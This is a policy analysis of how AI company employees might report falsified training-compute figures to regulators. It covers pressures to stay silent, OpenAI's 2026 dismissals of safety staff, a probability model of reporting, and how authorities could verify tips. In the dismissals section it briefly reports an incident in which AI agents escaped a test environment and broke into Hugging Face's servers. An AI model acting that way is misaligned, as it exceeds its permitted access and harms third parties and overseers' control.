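An engineer who knows that a compute figure is false still has to decide whether to tell an authority. Nobody appears to have measured how often AI staff report false figures. A simple probability model can show how much detection depends on their willingness to report, but it helps to know first what they stand to lose.

### Pressures to stay silent

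AI companies pay many employees partly in equity, which usually vests (becomes theirs to keep) over several years. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, put nearly $2 million of vested equity at risk by refusing to sign a promise never to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to Sayidali and colleagues. An employee who reveals a false compute figure today would more likely lose unvested equity, because dismissal normally stops vesting.

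In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. According to Whistleblower Network News' *Open letter from OpenAI employees highlights concerns around oversight and whistleblower protections*, they asked companies to set up anonymous channels to the board and regulators, and to stop punishing people who go public. OpenAI replied that it agreed that rigorous debate was needed and that it already had an anonymous hotline, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024).

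Whistleblowers also told the SEC that OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements were illegally restrictive. Senator Grassley (2024), who later introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the agreements might be stifling protected disclosures to regulators.

Misreported compute is in one respect easier to report than the dangers described in the letter, because failing to notify the European Commission of a model already breaks the law. But an engineer who remembers signing a strict agreement may not know that the law overrides parts of it.

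The job market and immigration rules probably add to the pressure not to report. Only a few companies train models near the compute thresholds, so an engineer known for reporting one of them may have few others to apply to. An engineer on an employer-sponsored visa who loses their job may have to leave the country if no other sponsor hires them in time. There is little public evidence of how strongly either factor affects reporting, and strong demand for AI skills must offset some of the risk.

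Staff may also doubt that a misreported compute figure is worth risking their careers over. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon left Anthropic after three years of pre-training research there and at OpenAI, and his resignation letter drew more than 100 million views within days, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). Pre-training is the main stage of training, so the people who work on it are among the most likely to know a model's compute. But Coxon warned that AI could become too powerful for humans to control, and he was due to repeat that warning to the New York City Council in October, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). Someone willing to resign over that might not risk anything to report a figure that is 15% too low, but might well report a concealed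 run if the model seemed dangerous.

### OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired safety staff Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of an incident in which its AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a non-profit evaluation group that OpenAI had asked to investigate the incident independently.

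OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company also alleged a pattern of misconduct but gave no specifics, and it did not link the dismissals to METR (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

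The three dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, which he considered his job. Wang said the reason she was given was her access to an executive's email. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter from Korbak, Wang and Balesni to the company's safety bodies, says that she had received the access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, and that when she opened a sensitive email by accident, she told the executive within minutes. Balesni had been working on an agreement between companies to keep AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a commentary critical of the company, reports that he says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations.

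Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. None of the three says they reported a breach of law to an authority, so the case does not show how OpenAI would treat someone who did. The case could still discourage reports. Korbak and colleagues wrote that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak, and that staff could no longer tell which conduct was safe. They have an interest in saying so, but staff could be afraid even if the three are wrong about why OpenAI fired them.

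An earlier dismissal was similarly hard to interpret. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that hardly anyone could prove such a dismissal was retaliation, and that other employees notice this.

The October case may most affect what employees tell auditors. Koch notes that OpenAI fired the three employees two days after its president signed a White House accord under which AI companies would work with an external auditor or evaluator. The emissions cases suggest that some insiders speak up only when an outsider is already asking questions. An auditor who asks about chip-hours gives an engineer that opportunity, but after the firings the engineer may be less sure that it is safe to answer fully.

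### Reasons to report

OpenAI's written rules are more favourable to whistleblowers than the dispute might suggest. Its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated 12 January, lets anyone who works for the company, including contractors, report to an outside authority without telling the company first. It lists the California Attorney General's hotline for reporting breaches of SB 53. The internal channel accepts anonymous reports, and the company aims to acknowledge a report within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days.

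The same policy lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct. An engineer can therefore report a suspicion about compute to the Attorney General, but might break the rules by reporting it to METR. An accompanying web page, OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy*, also bars current and former staff from revealing trade secrets unless the law protects the disclosure.

AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called OpenAI's new policy the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies. Anthropic's published policy is narrower. AIWI points out that it covers only suspected failures to follow the company's own safety framework, and that separate, unpublished policies cover other breaches of law. An Anthropic engineer who suspected a false figure in an EU filing might therefore have to look elsewhere for the procedure. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing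 policies* (2025), a survey of companies, listed misleading regulators about AI capabilities as a possible concern. A false compute figure is close to that category but does not fit it exactly.

A good whistleblowing policy increases reporting only if staff know about it and trust it. AIWI says it has evidence that many AI employees do not know, understand or trust their company's policy. Support groups outside the company can help by telling an engineer which authority to approach and what the law protects before the engineer decides whether to report.

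Many AI staff also care a great deal about safety. The October letter mentions an employee petition, Pacing the Frontier, that 394 people at OpenAI signed. Signing with hundreds of colleagues is much less risky than reporting alone, but the number of signatures suggests that concern is common. But concern for safety does not always lead to disclosure. The three dismissed employees denied leaking a story about less monitorable AI systems, and said the leak had undermined their efforts to get companies to agree on limits.

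### A simple model

A standard formula combines the two factors that Baker and colleagues stressed, the number of people involved and their loyalty. If n people know that a figure is false, and each has a probability p of reporting it to an authority within a year, the chance that at least one reports is:

1 - (1 - p)^n

The term (1 - p)^n is the chance that all n people stay silent. The table gives results for three assumed values of p.

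| Yearly chance that one person reports (p) | 10 people know | 30 people know | 300 people know |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 3% | 26% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 14% | 78% |
| 2% | 18% | 45% | 99.8% |

If each person's annual chance of reporting, p, is 0.5%, a group of 300 would probably produce a report within one year. A group of ten would need a p of almost 7% to have an even chance of producing one in that time.

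Here, n includes only the people who know that the compute report is false or missing. If three people know both the true and the reported utilisation, and each has a 0.5% chance (p) of blowing the whistle, the chance that at least one does is 1.5%, even if 300 people worked on the run.

The formula also gives everyone the same p, but a compliance officer who has just resigned is probably more likely to report than a manager who ordered the false figure. One person with a 10% chance of reporting raises the overall chance of a report as much as 21 people with a 0.5% chance each. A company can lower both n and p by choosing a small, loyal group to handle the figure. If it chose ten people with a p of 0.1%, the chance of a report would be about 1%.

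### When silence spreads

The model's most doubtful assumption is that employees decide independently whether to report. Colleagues have the same manager and legal department, and they saw what happened to the last person who complained. If one engineer stays silent out of fear, others on the team probably do too.

In an extreme case, nobody at half of all companies would ever report, and p is 0.5% at the rest. The chance of a report when 300 people know then falls from 78% to 39%, but this scenario also halves the average p. If p is instead 1% at the companies where people do report, the average stays at 0.5% and the overall chance is 48%, so correlation alone removes 30 percentage points. With ten people, correlation lowers the chance only from 4.9% to 4.8%, because a group that small was unlikely to produce a report anyway.

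Waiting for a report is also less useful when silence is correlated within companies. If 300 employees each independently have a 0.5% chance per year of reporting a false figure, the chance of at least one report rises from 78% after one year to 95% after two. If no employee would ever report at half of the companies, the chance rises only from 39% to 48%. In that case, a company with a false figure and no report after one year has an 82% chance of being one of the silent ones.

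Employees can also make each other more likely to report. At Volkswagen, around 50 employees came forward after the company offered an amnesty. This helps a regulator less than it might seem, since most of the benefit comes after someone has already drawn attention to the problem. But two engineers who trust each other may report together when neither would have reported alone, and the model that assumes employees decide independently doesn't account for such cases.

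### Reports that arrive before release

A report can arrive within a year and still be too late to affect the model's release. If people learn of the misreporting six months before release and p is 0.5% a year, the chance of a report in time is 53% with 300 people, compared with 78% for a full year. The chance of a report in time falls to 7% with 30 people and 2.5% with ten.

These figures assume that people are as likely to report in the first week as in the last. But they may wait, as some ship crews and SEC whistleblowers did. If nobody reports in the first three months, the chance that at least one of 300 people reports falls to 31%. If nobody ever reports at half of the companies, it also halves, to about 16%.

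Insiders have even less time to report before release if the company produces the false figure shortly beforehand. If the company settles the figure in its technical documentation one month before release, and ten people know it is false, the chance of a report in that month is 0.4%. Early reports are most likely for a large concealed training run, which hundreds of people may know about for months, if those people also realise that the company is hiding it.

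### Grimes's leak model

The best-known attempt to estimate such a rate from real cases is by Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*. He wanted to show that very large conspiracies, such as a faked moon landing, would soon collapse because someone would leak. His formula for the chance of exposure after t years, when N people know throughout, is:

L = 1 - e^(-t x (1 - (1 - p)^N))

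Grimes estimated p from three scandals that insiders exposed. He assumed the chance of exposure had reached at least 50% by the time each one became public, then solved the formula for p.

| Scandal | People counted | Years before exposure | Estimated p per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, a surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA) | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million |
| Tuskegee study, which withheld treatment from men with syphilis | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million |
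| Unsound forensic evidence at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

Grimes used the lowest value, about 4 in a million, for his main results. For 300 people, it implies a 0.12% chance of exposure in a year, while the FBI value implies about 7%, nearly 60 times as much. At the lowest value, more than 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with no more than a 5% chance of a leak.

The formula treats the chance of at least one leak in a year as if it were the average number of leaks. This makes little difference at these low rates but matters at higher ones. With 300 people and a p of 0.5%, the formula gives 54% instead of the 78% from the simple model. Its one-year result can never exceed 63%, however many people know.

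*Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (nmrqip, 2016), a comment by a reader of the journal, showed a more serious error. The formula fails when the number of people changes over time, because the chance that a secret has already come out can then appear to fall. Grimes accepted the point. The error does not affect results for a fixed number of people, including those given here. Another commenter objected that nobody could get a general value of p from three cases when the value for one is more than 50 times as high as the values for the others.

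Hagen (2022) argues more broadly, in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, that the sample behind the estimate probably makes leaks look more common than they are. All three secrets in it came out, and nobody knows how many similar ones did not. Grimes acknowledged this possible bias but thought his other choices more than offset it.

Counting whole organisations had the largest effect of those choices. The 30,000 people in the PRISM case were the NSA's entire staff, and Grimes said that far fewer probably knew about the programme. If only 300 people knew, the same method gives a p of about 410 in a million, and the yearly chance of exposure for a group of 300 rises from 0.12% to about 12%. The 0.12% figure therefore results mostly from how he counted, and it would be a mistake to use it as a forecast for an AI company where 300 people actually know.

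Hagen also disputes the assumption that any leak exposes the secret. Mark Klein, a technician at the telephone company AT&T, revealed in 2006 that his employer was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data, but this had little effect. Two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also revealed relevant information without much effect. Edward Snowden succeeded in 2013 because he had proof. At the FBI, Frederic Whitehurst sent his superiors hundreds of letters over several years before the scandal became public. Grimes's p is thus the rate of successful exposure, and the rate of reporting could be much higher. The difference matters to a compute regulator because a tip that would achieve nothing in a newspaper might be enough for the AI Office to request the right logs.

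Hagen also objects, building on the philosopher M R. X. Dentith, that the model is supposed to describe conspirators, but none of the people who exposed the three scandals had taken part in the wrongdoing. This objection is weaker when the model is applied to compute, because most engineers who could expose a false compute figure would not have taken part in the wrongdoing either.

### What would narrow the estimate

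Nobody knows p for AI companies, and the evidence from accounting fraud is not enough to determine it. Employees appear to be the first to expose between one in 25 and one in eight frauds. That implies a p of 0.02% to 0.07% if 100 people knew about each fraud for two years, or 0.2% to 0.7% if only ten did. The assumed 0.5% is near the top of the second range and far above the first, so the 78% chance that at least one of 300 people reports could easily be too high.

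Published counts of reports are of limited help, because ten reports could come from a few violations that staff were very willing to report or from many that they were slightly willing to report. Random audits could be used to estimate the share of violations that insiders report. Suppose that auditors examined training records and found 20 violations, each known to about 100 people for a year, and that insiders had already reported four of them. The formula would then give a p of about 0.22%. With only 20 cases, the 95% confidence interval for p would run from about 0.06% to 0.6%, even before allowing for mistakes in counting who knew. Auditors would therefore need to record how many people knew of each violation, when they learned of it, and whether anyone reported it.

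Anonymous surveys could produce useful evidence sooner. Asking engineers whether they would report a false figure is likely to exaggerate their willingness, because saying yes in a survey carries no risk. A more informative survey would ask whether they have ever seen the company give an authority a figure they believed was false, whom they told, and how long they waited. Repeating the survey after a well-publicised dismissal, or after a regulator introduced awards, would show whether either had changed behaviour. Comparing answers within and between companies would also show how much silence depends on the individual and how much on the company.

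## Receiving a tip and checking whether it is true

After an engineer sends a tip, the authority still has to check whether it is true. Suppose a European developer trained a model on 6,250 H100s. In its technical documentation, the developer states that the run lasted 41 days at 41% utilisation, or 0.90 x 10^25 FLOP, just under the EU's threshold. An engineer tells the AI Office that the same job ran for 100 days. If all 100 days count, the total is 2.2 x 10^25 FLOP.

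*Management of Allegations* (2024), a handbook for US Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff, sets out a detailed procedure for handling reports from the nuclear industry. Much of it would also suit tips about misreported AI training compute.

### Taking the report

Protecting the source comes first, because an authority cannot undo the disclosure of a name. The NRC tells its staff a source's name only if they need it, keeps the name out of file titles, and normally refuses to confirm or deny to a company that a particular person came forward. It also warns people early on that it may have to identify them in some circumstances, including an investigation of deliberate wrongdoing, which would cover most cases of false compute figures. An AI regulator that copied this rule unchanged could promise an engineer very little. An anonymous inbox like the AI Office's is safer because the office has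 no name to reveal.

Passing a tip between agencies adds to the risk of identifying the whistleblower, and California's hotline exists partly to refer calls elsewhere. The law firm BKLW's *SEC Enforcement Manual 2026* describes a useful safeguard at the SEC, where staff must consult the whistleblower office before they share potentially identifying information with another agency.

The authority should then ask how the engineer knows. The figure of 100 days could have come from a dashboard, a planning slide or a colleague's remark. Asking who else could see the same record helps the authority judge the evidence and work out how easily the company could trace the tip.

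The file should separate what the engineer saw from what they concluded. The engineer saw on a dashboard that a job ran on 6,250 chips from 1 March to 8 June. They inferred that the whole job trained the final model because its name stayed the same throughout. They also believe the company lied to the Commission, although they have never read the documentation.

The inference about the final model is the weakest part. If the developer abandoned the first 59 days as a failed run and restarted from scratch, 41 days is the correct figure. If it resumed from saved parameters, the earlier days count too. The launch settings for the last 41 days should show which saved parameters, if any, the job loaded. The NRC's procedure allows for both outcomes, since staff can close a case by accepting the facts as true and explaining why they break no rule.

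An earlier tip that came to nothing is a poor reason to dismiss a new one. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, complained that the NRC had sometimes dismissed tips for this reason even when the new whistleblower had information that the earlier case had not covered.

### Comparing the tip with the declaration

For a model under the threshold, the AI Office may have no declaration on file, so it would have to request the technical documentation. It should then compare the figures in the documentation with those in the tip, line by line. In this case, the number of chips and the utilisation agree, and the only dispute is over 59 days.

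At the NRC, a review board normally meets within 30 days to decide how to handle an allegation. Until then, staff generally do not test the allegation or discuss it with the company unless there is an urgent danger. That could be too slow for allegations about compute, because a developer may routinely delete job logs. An early demand to preserve records would help, but it would also warn the company, so the demand should cover a broad class of records, such as the logs and invoices for every job on more than 1,000 chips in the past two years. The authority should also keep an untouched copy of anything the engineer supplied.

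The NRC generally avoids asking a company for information if the request could expose the source, compromise an investigation or go to the managers accused in the tip. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that the AI Office's power to demand documents applies to model providers. The Office will therefore usually have to ask the company it suspects, but it can still check the answers as the NRC does. NRC staff independently check part of every response, for instance by confirming that a calculation the company cites exists or by carrying out their own inspection. If the company interviewed employees, it must explain what it asked them and how it decided how many to interview.

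### Finding confirmation without exposing the source

The records that would best settle the dispute are also the most likely to expose the engineer.

| Record | What it could show in this case | What it would leave open | Risk to the engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices | The developer paid for 100 days of chip time | What the chips did | Low, since finance staff and suppliers have copies |
| Chip inventory | The developer had 6,250 chips available | When they ran | Low |
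| Power use | The chips were busy during the disputed 59 days | Whether that work counts | Low |
| Job logs and launch settings | Whether the last 41 days built on the first 59 | Little, if the logs are complete | High if the request names the job |
| Interviews | Why the job restarted and who chose the figure of 41 days | Whether the answers are true | High if investigators see only one team |

Evidence of the electricity use would be easy to find. At full load, 6,250 H100s draw about 4.4 megawatts, so 59 days of work would use about 6.2 million kilowatt-hours, before cooling. But this evidence wouldn't distinguish a failed run from a successful one, since both use the same amount of electricity.

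If the AI Office asks for the launch settings of the job that started on 1 March, the company will realise that someone has described that job. If only four people could open the settings, the company will suspect those four. The Office could instead request the logs and settings of every training job on more than 1,000 chips that year, without using the job's internal name or the engineer's figures. It could also send the same request to several developers. Christoph suggests that early requests to every company that signed the EU's code of practice would establish a routine baseline for supervision. Routine requests would also hide the few that began with a tip. In interviews, investigators can ask several teams the same questions and give each person the same amount of time.

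A wider request takes longer to answer and gives the authority more to read. It also may not work at a small developer that ran only one large job all year. In that case, the engineer should have a say in whether the request is worth the risk. The NRC makes reasonable efforts to tell a source before it writes to the company, and considers any objection.

In very rare cases, the NRC announces that an inspection began with an allegation so that other employees can come forward. It discusses this with the source first. An AI regulator might do the same if it needed a second witness and many people could have made the first report.

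### How likely a tip is to be true

A tip is a lead, not proof, even when most of the people who send tips are honest. Assume that 5% of developers misreport, and that a tip arrives in 40% of those cases and about 4% of honest developers. Among 1,000 developers, 50 misreport and 20 of them are the subject of a tip. The other 950 are honest, but 38 of them are the subject of a tip too. The chance that a tip is true is therefore:

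20 / (20 + 38) ≈ 34%

The tip raises the probability of misreporting from 5% to 34%, but about two-thirds of tips would still concern honest developers, often because of an innocent miscount. A 34% probability is ample reason to request documents but far too low to justify a fine.

Judging by accounting fraud, probably fewer than 40% of violations produce a tip. But the probability that a tip reflects a real violation depends on the ratio between the tip rates for violations and for honest cases. If tips arrived in 10% of violations and 1% of honest cases, that probability would still be 34%. At 10% and 4%, it would fall to 12%.

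Now suppose the AI Office obtains the launch settings. Assume that such a record would support the tip in 80% of true cases, because some logs are missing or unclear, and in 10% of false ones. Of the 20 true tips, 16 would pass the test, along with 3.8 of the 38 false ones:

16 / (16 + 3.8) ≈ 81%

A second record of the same strength, whose errors were independent of the first's, would raise the probability to 97%. If the first record did not support the tip, the probability would drop to about 10%.

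Power readings would add much less, because a failed run looks the same on an electricity bill. If the readings supported the tip in 95% of true cases and 70% of false ones, they would raise the probability only from 34% to 42%. A second engineer who read the same dashboard would also add little, because both would make the same mistake about the restart. An investigator should therefore look for a record that would be different if the company's innocent explanation were true.

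### Meeting staff before anyone complains

Baker and colleagues propose a programme that gives employees regular opportunities to report. The developer would periodically send relevant staff to a nearby building that the authority controls. All visits could last the same length of time, so that the length of a visit would not reveal who had made a report.

During the visit, employees could use a supervised computer to check the developer's declarations about their own work. Representatives of the company and the authority would be present, but neither could see the screen. The authority would take away only a hash, a short code that is calculated from a file and changes if anyone edits the file. By comparing hashes, it could confirm that the company had shown its staff the same declarations it made elsewhere.

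Employees could describe a suspected violation and say where to look, but they could not hand over models, data or code outside a secure system. The company and the authority would agree in advance on which questions officials could ask, so that employees could tell the company if officials pressed them for other secrets. To discourage invented claims, the authority could pay rewards only for allegations it had confirmed independently.

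Baker and colleagues designed these measures for agreements between states. They included the secure building and the offer of asylum because a government might watch engineers on video or tamper with their computers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also recommends asylum, along with interviews at neutral sites, and estimates that both whistleblower programmes and interviews could be ready within a year. An engineer in Paris does not need asylum and can use the AI Office's inbox from a personal phone. Baker and colleagues accept that anonymous internet channels may be adequate for people not under close watch. A domestic regulator also does not need the elaborate computer arrangement, because it is entitled to read the declaration.

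The most valuable part to borrow is letting staff check declarations, because more people would then know when a figure is false. In the simple model, where each person who knows has a 0.5% chance of reporting within a year, increasing their number from three to 60 raises the chance of at least one report from 1.5% to 26%. Engineers would need to see only the chips, dates and utilisation for their own job. Meeting 300 employees for 20 minutes each would take an official 100 hours a year.

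Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 requires developers to send staff to such meetings, so a regulator would need the developers' consent or a new legal power. California would also need developers to declare their training compute, so that staff have a figure to check. Until they do, officials could ask whether any model the employee worked on was trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and compare the answer with the company's published reports.

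### Whether to pay for tips

Financial awards appear to have encouraged insiders to expose healthcare fraud and pollution from ships, but neither the AI Act nor SB 53 offers them. One objection to awards is that they attract false claims. Paying only for confirmed tips deters people from inventing violations, but it does little to deter an engineer who has sincerely miscounted the compute and loses nothing by reporting it.

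Suppose awards raised the share of violations that produce a tip from 40% to 60%, and doubled the share of honest developers who are reported from 4% to 8%. Among 1,000 developers, there would be 30 true tips and 76 false ones. The chance that a tip is true would fall from 34% to 28%. The authority would hear about ten more violations but would have to check 38 more honest developers. That seems worthwhile if the check begins with documents that the developer must keep anyway.

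Critics of the shipping awards raised a more serious objection, that awards may encourage people to delay reporting. An authority could reduce awards for late reports. It could also pay a fixed sum for a confirmed warning before release, even if the developer then corrects its figure and pays no fine. Such warnings are the most useful reports, but an engineer would get nothing for them if the scheme paid only a share of penalties.

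Developers could also object that awards encourage staff to take trade secrets as proof. The authority can weaken that incentive by paying as much for the location of a log as for a copy, and by refusing to pay anyone who takes model weights or training code. Some risk would remain, but chip counts, dates and utilisation are much less valuable to a competitor than the model itself. With these limits, the EU would probably gain from offering awards for reports of large violations. Awards are poorly suited to small discrepancies because those are hard to confirm.

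### Do the authorities have the staff?

An infrastructure engineer with the logs could probably check the example tip in a few days, but a lawyer working alone probably could not, because the case depends on what a saved set of parameters is and how a job resumes from one. The number of tips should be manageable, since 100 developers would produce about six at the rates assumed earlier. Awards could increase that number so much that sorting the tips would become a separate task.

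California seems to have little capacity to check such tips. The California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026) records that the governor proposed eight positions and $2.2 million for the state's Department of Justice to implement SB 53 in 2026–27, plus two positions for Cal OES. A California Legislature analysis of an earlier version of the bill described the department's eight posts as attorneys, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries, with help from outside consultants. None of those job titles suggests experience in training large models.

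Attorney General Bonta has tried to fill the gap. *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025) reported that he planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". By February he was expanding his office's expertise through an AI oversight programme, according to The Star's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). A bill that would have required him to run such a programme stalled in committee in August 2025 (CalMatters, *SB 69*, 2025). The Institute for Law & AI urges his office and Cal OES to work closely together. Cal OES has at least one relevant recruit, a member of the writing group for the Carnegie report by Ziosi and colleagues.

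The AI Office is better equipped. Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that it had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, and that most had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Much of the work of checking a compute tip is reading system logs, which security specialists are used to doing.

Christoph nevertheless considers the office badly under-resourced for its duties. He cites the group Pour Demain, which recommends that at least 160 people work on supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The office struggles to recruit because staff must be EU citizens and few Europeans have the right expertise, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The shortage may matter less for checking compute than for testing dangerous capabilities, since engineers from Europe's public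 supercomputing centres could also read job logs and estimate utilisation. Either authority could handle an occasional tip with a few such people on call.

### Combining insiders with power meters

Power meters would give an authority evidence that does not depend on anyone's willingness to talk. Baker and colleagues think a few standard electricity meters could measure a whole data centre's power use, while precise readings for each chip might require changes to the servers. A reading for the whole building is less exact, because analysts have to subtract the power used for cooling and other equipment. The pattern of power use can also help distinguish training from running models for customers.

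In the example, even if the engineer had never come forward, a meter could show that the chips had been training something for 100 days, but not whether the first 59 days contributed to the final model. The engineer may not know whether they did, but can tell the AI Office that a restart happened and which settings would explain it.

Insiders can also report attempts to evade the measurements. For example, a developer might power some chips from an unmetered generator or through a hidden cable, and the electrician who installed it could report this without knowing anything about FLOP. Baker and colleagues argue that technical checks and insiders strengthen each other, because defeating a check usually requires more accomplices. At present, an executive can remove 59 days from a report with the help of one or two people. If the authority also had meter readings, the developer would need either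 someone at the data centre to falsify them or a convincing explanation of what the chips were doing.

Security features inside the chips could eventually record their work more exactly. Baker and colleagues expect that developers will be able to bypass these features until researchers solve several technical problems, so electricity meters are the more realistic addition for now. An unexplained meter reading would also give investigators a reason to interview staff before anyone had sent a tip, and an engineer who answers their questions is less conspicuous than one who contacts the authority alone.
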